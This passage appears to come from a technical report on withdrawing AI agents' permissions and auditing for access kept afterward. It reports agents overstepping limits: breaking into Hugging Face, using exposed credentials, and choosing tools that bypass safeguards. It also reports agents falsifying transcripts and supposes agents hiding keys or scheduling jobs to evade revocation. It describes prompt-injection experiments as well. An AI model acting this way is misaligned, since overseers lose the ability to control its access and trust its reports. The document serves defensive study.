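Asking every service whether it has finished can give the wrong answer even if every reply is accurate. In Zhu and Wang's example, one service reports an empty outgoing queue just before sending a message, and another reports an empty incoming queue just before receiving it, so neither report includes the message. They solve this by giving each message a unique identifier and matching it to a final outcome: acceptance, refusal by a fence, or expiry.

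They then allow three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that the evidence accounts for all work under the old approval and every resource now refuses it.
- **Not-Quiescent** means that there is evidence of something still active, such as an open job or an undelivered message.
- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell.

Waiting doesn't confirm that a withdrawn permission has stopped working everywhere. A service that stops replying may have finished its work, or it may have lost its connection and still be about to act. If there is no way to inspect the service's work, block it or make it expire, an outside observer can't tell these cases apart, and the result can only be classed as Indeterminate.

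Even after a verdict of Quiescent, the agent may still be running under another approval, and any actions it completed earlier remain in effect. The verdict also covers only the services and routes on the company's list, so it would be wrong if the company forgot to list a route to the live servers.

A permission should count towards exposure until the monitor confirms that it has stopped working. If the monitor can't confirm this for the deployment key until ten steps after its subtask, the key adds 10 × 3 = 30 to the 20-step example's lowest exposure of 42, for a total of 72. For a severe permission, a developer should choose a service that can confirm revocation, or at least one that gives every credential a short expiry time.

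### Confirming a revocation

The following procedure combines these checks for the deployment permission:

1. Turn off automatic renewal and prevent anyone from issuing new permissions under the old approval.
2. Revoke the refresh token and any access tokens, and make the live servers refuse work under the old approval. If the issuer replies that it is unavailable, assume the token still works and try again.
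3. List the queued jobs, derived tokens, triggers and prepared changes that the permission created. Do this after the refusal takes effect, because an earlier list could miss a job that the agent adds in the meantime.
4. Cancel each item, move it to another valid approval or record that it took effect before the refusal. Match every message sent between services to an outcome.
5. Make a test call with the old credential and confirm that the live servers refuse it.
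6. Record one of the three verdicts. Unless it is Quiescent, do not start a subtask whose safety depends on the permission having ended.

The test call should go directly to the live servers. If it goes through the monitor, the monitor may block it, and the test won't show whether the servers would accept the key from someone else. The monitor or an administrator should make the call with a protected copy of the key, then delete the copy.

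The call also has to be harmless in case it succeeds. Asking the servers to reinstall the version they are running may be suitable, provided this needs the same permission as a real release. If the same call succeeds before revocation, a wrong address or a badly formed request can't be the reason it fails afterward. With a single-use key, the agent's real release serves as that first call.

Only an explicit refusal of the credential counts as a pass. A timeout or a general server error could hide a key that still works. A revocation can reach some servers late, so the tester should try several and repeat the call after the longest expected delay. Each derived token needs its own test. Test calls can't reveal a job already waiting in a queue, so the list in step 3 is necessary.

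Microsoft recommends that companies practise revocation, including disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials, as regularly as they test their other features. To rehearse this with the repair agent, a company could put a harmless job in the release queue, revoke the deployment permission and check that the live servers reject the job when it runs.

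## Handling requests to have a permission back

A rocket can't reattach a stage during flight, but an agent can ask for a permission it has lost. It may have a good reason, such as a test that fails after the monitor has withdrawn permission to edit the code. But if the monitor always agrees, an attacker can get a withdrawn permission back with one extra request. A developer has to decide which permissions the agent can never regain during a task, and what it must do to regain the others.

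### Two ways to give up a privilege on Unix

Unix systems have both reversible and one-way permission drops. Every process (a running program) has an effective user ID, which determines what it may do, and a saved user ID. A process running as root can call seteuid to change its effective ID to an ordinary user's while keeping root as its saved ID. According to Linux man-pages' *seteuid(2)*, even an unprivileged process may switch its effective ID back to the saved one. The process can therefore become root again at any time, including when an attacker controls it.

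If a root process calls setuid instead, Linux replaces all its user IDs and the process can't return to root. Linux man-pages' *setuid(2)* warns that this call can fail even for root, and that a program must check for the failure. Otherwise the program may keep running with full privileges.

A process can also gain privileges by starting a program that has more of them. The no_new_privs flag prevents this. According to *No New Privileges Flag* in the Linux kernel documentation, a process that sets the flag can't unset it, and neither can any process it starts. The flag covers only privileges gained by starting a program. With the flag set, a process with root as its saved ID could still return to root, and any process could still accept an open file from another.

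A process also can't remove a system-call filter once it has installed one (Kerrisk, 2023, *System Programming for Linux Containers*). An unprivileged process must set no_new_privs before installing a filter. Otherwise, it could start a privileged program under a filter designed to make that program misbehave. The process can add more filters, and its child processes inherit them (Linux kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*). Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* and OpenBSD's *pledge* describe similar mechanisms, which let a program tighten its restrictions but never loosen them.

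These restrictions bind a process and its descendants but not its parent, so an unrestricted parent can start a new process with full access. An agent system can do the same by running each subtask in a worker that gives up access permanently. If the work has to resume, the monitor starts a new worker, which begins without the old worker's context.

### When an agent can afford a one-way drop

A one-way drop suits a permission that the agent will rarely need again and that could do serious damage. Let p be the chance that the agent needs the permission again, C the cost of finishing without it, and c the cost of a second grant. Let q be the chance that a second grant leads to misuse, and D the damage that would follow. The one-way drop is better when

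p × (C − c) < q × D

Suppose a person needs two hours to finish the work without the permission, and a second grant takes five minutes. If the agent that migrates customer records needs write access again in one run out of 50, a one-way drop adds an average of 115/50 = 2.3 minutes per run. That is a short delay in exchange for protecting the customer table while the agent reads bug reports from strangers. If the repair agent needs to edit code again in half its runs, the same policy adds nearly an hour per run, so its edit permission should be recoverable. A developer can estimate the left side of the formula from records of earlier runs, but the right side is usually a guess.

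The agent can also give up the deployment key permanently, even though a faulty release may have to be reversed, because a person or a separate agent can restore the old version. Neither needs to have read the customers' tickets to do so.

A drop is one-way only if the agent can't change its own permissions. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends setting a permission boundary for every agent role, a maximum that holds even if somebody rewrites the role's other policies. An administrator can still raise this maximum, so it is permanent only for the agent.

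### Rules for a second grant

Restoring a permission is usually riskier than granting it the first time, because the agent has read more in the meantime. When the repair agent's tests fail at step 14, its context may contain a customer's ticket and the output of outside packages, and either could be the real reason it asks for the permission back.

Before restoring a permission, the monitor should require a new trusted event, as PORTICO does, and ignore the agent's explanation. A refused call doesn't count as such an event because it shows only that the agent tried something. AWS warns that administrators commonly make the mistake of widening an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether it needed the access, and then never revoking the added permissions.

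The second grant of edit access can also be narrower than the first. Nobody knew which files needed changing before the first edit, but after a failed test the monitor can limit the agent to the files it has already changed. In the 20-step example, keeping edit access through the three testing steps adds 6 units of exposure to every run. A second grant lasting two steps adds 4 units, and only in runs where a test fails.

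Repeated requests need a limit because each one gives the approver another chance to make a mistake. If an approver wrongly accepts 10% of harmful requests, independently each time, an agent that can make ten such requests has a 65% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9^10). Limiting the agent to two requests lowers the chance to 19%.

After that limit, a person should decide. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation shown to that person from facts the permission system holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the agent has already had access to. An injected instruction could control an explanation written by the agent itself. In their example, an unanswered request lapses after 30 minutes.

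For the repair task, the rules might be:

| Permission | What allows a second grant | Scope | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | A test shows that the reported fault doesn't exist | The ticket behind the report | 2, then a person decides |
| Edit code | The monitor's tests fail | Files the agent has already changed | 3, then a person decides |
| Install and test | The agent saves a new change | The same packages as before | Once per edit grant |
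| Deploy | Nothing | None | A person handles any reversal |
| Send report | The mail system rejects the message | The same recipients | 1, then a person decides |

Because an agent can fail its tests deliberately, the scope and the limit matter as well as the event.

### From repeated prompts to standing approval

People who see many permission prompts tend to approve them. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic then introduced a mode in which language models make these decisions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarises two tests of that mode. In Anthropic's own test on 52 actions by overeager agents, the models failed to stop 17%, or about nine. An outside stress test reported a miss rate as high as 81% and found that 36.8% of actions were never sent to the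 models for a decision.

Another way to reduce prompts is to store the user's approval of an action, so that the agent can perform matching actions without asking again. Each later use is in effect a new grant, but nobody considers whether it is justified. If the 20-step agent stored every approval, each permission would start when needed and never end. The agent's exposure would rise from 42 to 107 and keep growing after the task.

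Zhang and colleagues examined how eight coding agents store approvals, in releases mostly from August and September 2026. They traced each approval through the agent's source code, then checked the result by running the agent. Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode all saved rules that allowed later actions. The other four relied on general settings, approvals limited to one conversation, or stored refusals.

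The saved rules were often broader than the action the user had approved. If a user let Gemini CLI use "chmod" to change one file's access settings, it saved permission for every later chmod command. Codex saved the opening words of a command but not the task, project or reason for the approval, and the rule also applied in other projects.

The researchers measured the effect using ordinary tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents. They built up approvals over a series of tasks, then checked a separate set of actions that normally need approval. The table gives the share that could run without an approval prompt.

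| Agent | What a stored approval matches | Share unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 1.00 after one task |
| Gemini CLI | Any command with the same name | 0.12 after one task, 0.44 after two, 0.84 after 64 |
| Codex | Any command with the same opening words | 0.12 after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 0.11 after 64 tasks |

Goose's result probably reflects how much of this work goes through a single command-line tool, since one approval of that tool covers everything done with it. Codex and OpenCode had almost the same result, although OpenCode's rule is stricter as written. How much a stored approval exposes depends on the wording of the rule and on whether later work resembles earlier work.

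### How much stored approvals help an attacker

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether approvals from ordinary work made later prompt injections more successful. They ran 508 attack cases from AgentDojo on six language models, with software that imitated the agents' approval rules. They set the series of earlier tasks for each case without checking whether the resulting approvals would help the attack, so any help was a coincidence.

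The table shows how often attacks succeeded after 64 earlier tasks, depending on how precisely the system matched stored approvals to new actions. A "related resource" might be another email address at the same company.

| Model | Same tool | Related resource | Exact resource | Current task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
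| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment treated every approval prompt as a refusal, so no attack succeeded on any model without stored approvals. The increase in attack success of up to 35.1 percentage points is therefore relative to a user who always refuses. The increase would be smaller for a user who approves nearly everything, because the prompts would have stopped few attacks.

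The researchers split the success rate into three parts:

success = attempts × share of attempts that run unprompted × share of those that achieve the attacker's goal

For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, this gives 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279. The model was about as easy to manipulate as before, with its rate of attempts rising only from 36.8% to 40.8%. But stored approvals had removed the check on its actions, so the share of attempts that ran without a permission prompt rose from zero to 99.5%. Llama and Claude stayed near zero because they rarely attempted the harmful action. Claude attempted it in only one case at each stage, and by the end the system would have allowed that attempt too.

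No attacks succeeded when approvals were limited to the current task, because every attack in the set required something outside that task. This shows that the limit blocks reuse between tasks, but not that it stops every injection. The result came from testing PAuth's task limit without its other checks. With Progent's generated rules, at most 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the real versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases. In each case, the agent ran a command that matched an earlier approval, but something the command depended on had changed, so the command had a different effect. Stored approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 points. Goose, which had the broadest rules, was affected in four of the five kinds of case and Gemini CLI in three, while Codex was affected only slightly.

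That average doesn't estimate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers kept only the 55 of 133 candidates in which they had confirmed that the change altered the command's effect. They chose these cases before running any agent, so the selection didn't favour one product over another. The largest increases, of 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, came from a category with only two cases.

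### The trade-off between safety and reuse

Limiting each approval to its task prevents this kind of reuse, but the user has to approve the same harmless action again in every task. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gives up the main benefit of storing approvals. Matching approvals to the exact resource keeps some of that benefit, but an approval can still match after the action's effect has changed. For example, an approval to run a release script still matches after somebody adds a line to the script.

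Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the relevant circumstances along with the approval and checking them each time. The monitor could keep a fingerprint of the release script, a short code computed from its contents. If the fingerprint changes, the monitor asks the user again and shows what is different. It is hard to decide which circumstances to record, because a script may depend on other programs, settings and files. The monitor misses dangerous changes if it records too few and brings back the constant prompts if it records too many. Zhang and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

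Until somebody solves this, a developer can store approvals for frequent, easily reversed actions, such as running tests on an isolated machine, and require a new decision for any action with severe consequences. When a closing event ends a permission, it should also delete any stored approval for that permission. Otherwise, the agent could regain the permission by repeating an approved action.

### Why agents ask for more than they need

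Fewer unnecessary requests would mean fewer prompts. The earlier finding that six of 11 agents chose needlessly powerful tools comes from ToolPrivBench, the set of tests in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* by Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026). Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can each complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and records, and the other three bypass those safeguards, for instance by writing directly to the database.

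The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. It ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The ranking matters less than the pattern, since stronger models have come out since then.

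Tool failures caused most of the unnecessary use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Agents were also more likely to use administrator access or skip a safety check than to act on more users or systems than the task required. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42% for using administrator access, 46% for skipping a safety check and 13% for acting on too many users or systems.

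When a monitor drops a permission, the agent's calls that depend on it fail. ToolPrivBench tested temporary errors rather than refusals, but an agent might react to both by asking for broader access. When refusing a call, the monitor should therefore tell the agent that the permission has ended and name any permitted alternative.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using more powerful tools than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of such tools fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still choose an administrator's tool for a legitimate task, because that choice doesn't look like a harmful request.

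### Making each request cost more

An approval prompt usually looks the same whether the agent has almost no access or is one permission away from being able to steal data. Parkinson and colleagues propose grading requests by what the agent already holds, an approach they call elastic least privilege. The agent has a small set of permanent permissions and a budget for temporary ones. Every temporary permission uses up budget each minute:

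cost per minute = combination multiplier × sum of (weight × repeat factor)

The combination multiplier, described earlier, is 1.5 or 3, depending on how many of Meta's three properties the session has. The repeat factor starts at 1 and increases with each recent request, including refused ones. In their example, each request adds 0.25 to the factor for the next request, and this addition halves every 30 minutes.

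Suppose an agent is repairing a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. After six minutes, the agent requests write access, which has a weight of 3 and a repeat factor of 1.22. Because the agent can now publish changes as well as read untrusted text, the multiplier doubles to 3 for both permissions, and the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3 × 1.22) ≈ 14 units per minute. The agent finishes in six more minutes and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

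When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its temporary permissions. This limits total exposure whatever the agent does:

temporary exposure ≤ starting budget + refill rate × minutes + any extra the owner approves

If exposure is counted in minutes instead of steps, a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 per minute allows at most 900 units in an hour.

The same example includes an injected instruction to collect and publish private code. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system then combines the remaining requests into one message, which shows the owner that an agent meant to be summarising public issues is asking for 22 private repositories. The owner can judge this much more easily than 22 separate prompts. The rule against combining all three properties, not the budget, prevents the agent from publishing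 the code, even after it has lost access to the repositories.

These figures come from a small simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. The design also lets an attacker block legitimate work by using up the budget. If the agent needs a permission in task after task, the system proposes a permanent grant, which the owner has to approve. This achieves much of what a stored "allow" does, but the owner makes the decision deliberately. The owner still has to review the permanent grants, since a series of reasonable additions can add up to excessive access. AWS recommends checking for unused access every quarter.

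### Teaching agents restraint

A privilege rating can influence an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using eight models on ToolPrivBench. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description but did not enforce the labels.

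Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, using a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. Labels about response time didn't help any model, so the content of the label mattered. But most of the improvement was only a delay, because Qwen3.5-397B now tried all three ordinary tools once and then turned to a powerful one, when a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

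Combining the labels with an instruction to use minimal permissions and retry at the same level raised that share to 51.1%, compared with 39.5% for the instruction alone. But for five of the eight models, the share stayed below a third even with the best arrangement. The labels also have to come from a source that an attacker can't edit.

Avoiding powerful tools can also leave work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and stopped, often explaining that it had avoided the powerful tools on purpose. It completed 19.9% of scenarios. The instruction raised this to 32.0%, probably because it told the model to retry.

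Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use less access. They gave it 1,500 tasks involving a command line and outside tools, each with a reviewed limit on how much access was sufficient. The limit covered six kinds of risk, including changing data, reading secrets and leaving lasting effects. Training rewarded the model for completing the task and penalised only access beyond the limit, so it did not discourage changes that the task required. It also penalised attempts that the test system blocked.

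On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share that succeeded but used excess access fell only from 4.56% to 0.79%, so most of the improvement came from completing more tasks. These figures are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that training run scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%.

The training made almost no difference on ToolPrivBench, where the rate of excess was 45.2% before it and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them involving temporary failures and tempting shortcuts like those in the benchmark. The rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the model was also instructed to use minimal permissions. Because the training didn't eliminate the excess, Tu and Tu recommend using it alongside permission checks, not in place of them.

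## Finding access that was kept after withdrawal

An agent doesn't have to request a withdrawn permission if it can still use it another way, such as through a copy of the credential in a log or held by another agent. The monitor's records would show that the permission ended on time, but not that a copy remained.

### Why deleting a secret proves little

A rocket stage can be in only one place, so it is easy to tell when it has gone. In the earlier two-stage example, the rocket begins its second burn at 20 tonnes if the first stage has separated and at 28 tonnes if it is still attached. The same thrust gives the lighter rocket 40% more acceleration, so flight controllers would soon know whether the separation had worked.

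A secret such as a deployment key can be copied without changing the original. An agent that deletes its key behaves the same whether that was the only copy or one of six. Even an honest agent's statement that it has given up a key is weak evidence, because the agent may not know that an earlier command printed the key into a log. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires a check outside the agent at every protected action, because "a cooperative process promise is insufficient".

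An agent's record of its own work can also be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the figure is approximate. It is still a good reason to use the records of the service that accepted a key to check what an agent did with it.

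Searching for copies of a secret is also unreliable. If five copies exist and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one missed copy is enough to restore access. Rotating the secret, which means issuing a new one and making the resource refuse the old one, disables all five copies without finding any. A test call can then check whether the old secret still works, which is much easier than the almost impossible task of checking whether anyone still has it.

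Rotating a secret doesn't remove what somebody created with the old one while it worked, such as another account, a scheduled job or a file of downloaded data. An auditor has to look for each of these separately, and it helps to know how they might have been created.

### Access kept by accident

Software that saves things by default is enough to create accidental copies. A failed command may print a key in its error message, which then enters the conversation, the log and that night's backup.

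With long-term memory, a secret can remain in more places. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that carry information from one task to the next, including preferences, unfinished commitments, permissions and credentials. They warn that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant that access to end. Deleting the original record may not help, because a summary or another derived copy can survive. They propose extending each deletion to everything derived from the deleted item.

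A review of 435 works found that research concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. A developer who adds a memory system to an agent should therefore test that deletion works. A simple test is to store a harmless marker, let the system summarise and back up its records, delete the marker and then search every store for it.

The best protection against accidental copies is a credential broker, which keeps the credential from the agent. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026 to send email, book travel and make purchases, works this way. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that Meta gives each account a virtual machine, a simulated computer in its cloud, which stores credentials for outside services separately from the agent. When the agent calls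 a service, a process named Sentinel inserts the real credential as the request leaves. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel also looks for a policy that allows the outgoing action and asks the user for approval if it finds none.

The protection fails if a user pastes a password or key into the conversation. The software can reduce that risk by providing a separate form for secrets and removing anything that looks like a key from the chat before the model reads it.

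### Checkpoints and forks

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that the agent can return to after a mistake. A fork starts two or more agents from the same state. Either can duplicate a permission without anyone deciding to grant it again.

Suppose the repair agent saves a checkpoint at step 16 with the deployment key loaded, and the monitor withdraws the key after step 17. The next day, someone restores the checkpoint to investigate a fault. If the live servers still accept the key, the restored agent can deploy without requesting permission. The problem is worse if the checkpoint includes the monitor, because the restored monitor will have an old list of grants that still allows deployment. The record of ended grants therefore has to be stored where restoring a checkpoint can't overwrite it.

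Forking an agent can also multiply its limits, as delegation did for the two purchasing agents described earlier. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent with a limit of 100 units produces two modified successors, and each passes a check that it is no more powerful than its parent. If both inherit the parent's grant, they can spend 200 units between them. After three rounds of forking, eight agents could spend 800 units.

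The successors can also split a dangerous combination of permissions. One may keep access to sensitive data while the other keeps the ability to send data outside. Each looks safer than the parent, but if they cooperate, they can do something nobody authorised.

Zhu and Wang solve the spending problem by dividing the parent's remaining allowance instead of copying it:

b1 + b2 + … + bn ≤ B − s

Here B is the parent's limit, s is what it has already spent, and each b is one child's share. A parent that has spent 30 of its 100 units can give its children at most 70 in total, such as 40 to one and 30 to the other. The system deactivates the parent and activates the children in one indivisible operation, because a crash between two separate operations could leave both generations active.

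The same system gives every generation of the agent a new number, even when its code is identical to an earlier version. Restoring old code therefore doesn't restore the old grant or refund money already spent. As in *DelegateGuard*, revoking an ancestor's authority also revokes the authority of descendants that depend on it. A descendant that was offline may still have a stored grant, but the system rejects that grant at the descendant's next action. The descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source.

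Zhu and Wang tested 32 authorisation decisions in two separate implementations, and all 64 results matched the rules. The system also passed 16 tests that crashed it at different points and 32 in which operations competed to finish first. These tests support the design's logic, but the prototype doesn't verify who is calling it. Its guarantees also hold only if every protected action passes through the checking software, so they don't cover actions taken with a secret that an outside service accepts directly.

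A simpler system can follow the same principle by leaving credentials out of checkpoints. When somebody restores or forks an agent, the new copy starts with no temporary permissions, and the monitor grants whatever its current subtask needs. This requires a few extra requests, but it prevents anyone from taking working credentials from an old checkpoint.

### Access kept by an attacker

An attacker who controls an agent for a few minutes has a reason to set up a way to regain access later. A copied token might let the attacker continue from another computer. An agent with permission to manage accounts could create a second login, and one with permission to schedule work could leave a job that runs every night. Text the attacker plants in the agent's long-term memory might influence it again in a later task. Withdrawing the original permission doesn't remove any of these.

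Binding a token to one process makes a copied token less useful. The process signs each request with a private key, and the service checks both the signature and the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. The key should be kept outside the agent's workspace and checkpoints, because a fork that copies both the token and the key defeats the binding. Binding also fails when an attacker can make the original process send the request.

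The Muse flaw of September 2026 shows how much one token can expose. Security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed that malware already running on a user's Mac could capture the token that controlled the agent. In his demonstration, the compromised session obtained a linked iPhone's location. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) reports that such a session could also request contacts, calendars and reminders from linked phones, but a request to send a message only prepared a draft.

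Wardle's attack went through the Mac app, and according to Columbus, the flaw did not defeat the cloud protections around Muse's stored credentials. Hiding secrets from an agent therefore prevents it from leaking them but doesn't prevent misuse by someone who can give it orders. The token that controls the agent needs at least as much protection as the agent's most powerful permission.

Meta changed the Mac app within a day to remove the setting behind the flaw. It described the problem as local because the attacker already had to be running code on the Mac, but Wardle pointed out that a remote attacker could trick a user into running that code. A software fix like this prevents new thefts, but a token that somebody has already copied still works until the company revokes it or it expires.

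Zhang and colleagues cite Muse as an example of authority that remains usable beyond the conditions that justified it. The accounts from Columbus and Tech Times UK describe access that users had delegated and that remained reachable through the account token. They don't describe an attacker keeping access after users withdrew it. Dropping permissions could still have limited the damage. If a user had let Muse read a calendar to plan one trip and then removed that access at the service, a stolen token would no longer have reached the calendar. Closing the app's window wouldn't have been enough, because the Mac app keeps running.

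### Access kept by the agent itself

An agent could also keep access deliberately, without any hostile aim. If approvals have delayed its work before, it might save a key to improve its chances of finishing the task. It could also create another account, schedule a job to run after its permission ends, or ask another agent to hold the key.

Several investigations from 2026 show that agents sometimes go beyond the access they receive:

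- Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- OpenAI found that agents in that attack used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.
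- Anthropic identified four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude had been described as working in a simulation but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

In these incidents, agents tried to get access that nobody had given them. None of the findings is direct evidence that agents keep access after somebody withdraws it. Most come from cybersecurity evaluations, which ask models to look for weaknesses and often run them without their usual safeguards. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would hide a key.

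The closest evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro's experiments, described earlier, in which agents sometimes acted on an approval that no longer applied. Those results don't cover credentials that an agent copied and saved to use later.

The reported incidents make it plausible that an agent would deliberately keep access, because agents have already shown some of the necessary behaviour separately. In the UK AISI challenge, an agent created fake online identities, and agents in the Hugging Face attack used exposed credentials and altered their transcripts. An agent that lost a permission could use similar methods to get around the loss. Agents can also communicate, so a monitor might withdraw a key from one agent while another still has it.

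Defences should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. Microsoft warns that an agent can bypass controls in an environment it can inspect or influence, and recommends enforcing limits outside the agent's reach. NVIDIA similarly argues that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. Its design caps each sub-agent's access, so a parent agent can't get around its own limits by starting a new one. The cap should also drop when the monitor withdraws one of the parent's permissions.

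### An audit after withdrawal

An audit checks for anything that rotation can't disable and for unapproved changes. The table shows how the main defences apply to what may remain after withdrawal.

| What may remain | Where to look | How to end the access |
|---|---|---|
| A copied secret | Logs, memory files, checkpoints, backups and other agents | Rotate the secret at the resource |
| Another account or key | The service's account list and record of issued keys | Disable the account or key |
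| A scheduled job | Schedulers on machines and at outside services | Delete the job or require a new approval |
| Stored data or programs | The workspace, shared folders and agent memory | Rebuild the workspace and delete unneeded data |

Queued work and derived tokens need the separate revocation checks described earlier. For the remaining items, the auditor can compare the system before and after the grant:

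unexplained additions = (items after − items before) − approved additions

Suppose the live servers had six accounts before the repair agent received its deployment key and eight afterwards. If the approved release created one service account, the auditor should disable the other new account while finding out who created it and why.

The comparison should include each account's permissions and a fingerprint of each job's contents. A count or list of names would miss changes that an attacker or agent made to existing items, such as giving an old account an administrator's role or making a nightly job run a different script. The comparison should also include stored approvals, which can restore access without a new account or key.

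The audit can follow these steps:

1. Before granting a severe permission, record the accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and stored approvals it could affect. Keep the record where the agent can't change it.
2. While the agent has the permission, collect the service's own log of actions and newly created items.
3. End the permission at the resource, rotate any secret the agent could have read, and stop the agent before it begins another subtask.
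4. Make a second record using an account the agent has never controlled. Compare it with the first and investigate every unexplained difference.
5. Search logs, memory and checkpoints for the old secret. Remove any copies found, even though the resource now refuses them, because they show where future secrets might leak.
6. Start the next subtask in a new workspace made from a trusted image. Transfer only the reviewed result, such as the code change, and leave behind other programs, settings and files.
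7. Watch for attempts to use the old secret, and repeat the comparison later to catch changes made by delayed work or agents that were offline.

The second record, like the list of queued jobs in a revocation, has to be made after the permission has ended. A busy service will also contain changes made by other people, so the auditor needs the service's creation log to tell those changes from the agent's. If the agent acted through someone else's account, the log may show the wrong source, so the auditor has reason to ask the person listed there about a change before accepting it.

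Auditors can easily miss API keys, which are secrets that programs use to call a service. Columbus notes that an employee can give Muse an API key without creating an OAuth grant, so a review of OAuth grants alone won't find it. The audit also has to cover records of issued keys, the agent's connections and activity at the service itself. Columbus found that Muse has an activity history for the individual user but found no equivalent central view for a company's security team, so a company may have to collect the evidence from each connected service.

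Rebuilding a workspace removes hidden programs and leftover files, but not a harmful line of code in the repair. Reviewing the repair and testing it on a machine without production credentials address that risk more directly than searching the old workspace.

A full audit after every subtask would take too much work for permissions such as reading public files. Developers can reserve audits for permissions that could cause serious harm, and routinely use short-lived credentials and fresh workspaces. If several runs share one key, rotating it after one run interrupts the others, and a later attempt to use the old key doesn't show which run leaked it. Developers should therefore give each run its own credential, so that a refused attempt to use it after withdrawal is evidence that a copy survived and identifies the run to investigate first.

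## Testing whether dropping permissions reduced harm

An audit can confirm that a permission has stopped working, but it can't show whether keeping the permission would have led to harm. Noyan's measurements and those in PrivAnalyzer have the same limit because they cover access rather than damage. To find out whether dropping permissions reduces harm, a tester has to run one agent that drops them and one that keeps them, and compare how much damage each does.

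### Changing only the revocation

Both agents should use the same model, start with the same permissions and receive the same grants at the same moments. When a closing event occurs, one agent loses the grant and the other keeps it. If their results differ, revocation is the likely cause.

Comparing with an agent that has full access throughout, as many real agents do, overstates the value of dropping permissions, because the agent that drops permissions also receives them later. In the 20-step example, dropping permissions saved only 65 of the 178 units of exposure, and granting them late saved the rest. The overstatement is almost threefold, and larger if the full-access agent also has permissions that no subtask needs.

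Yu and colleagues therefore separately assess whether an agent gets the right permissions, when it gets them and when it loses them. They point out that a system can grant permissions late and still build up just as much leftover access if it never revokes any.

A test of *Metis* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, removed both a permission check on sub-agents and a filter on the tools they could see. The system blocked a forbidden action when both protections were in place, but the action succeeded when neither was. This shows that the protections matter together, but because the test removed both at once, it doesn't show what either contributes alone.

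Even well-matched runs diverge after the closing event, because a refused call may lead the agent to a new plan. A tester can limit this by saving the agent's state just before the event and starting both runs from that copy, in a test environment with no live credentials.

### PORTICO with and without closing

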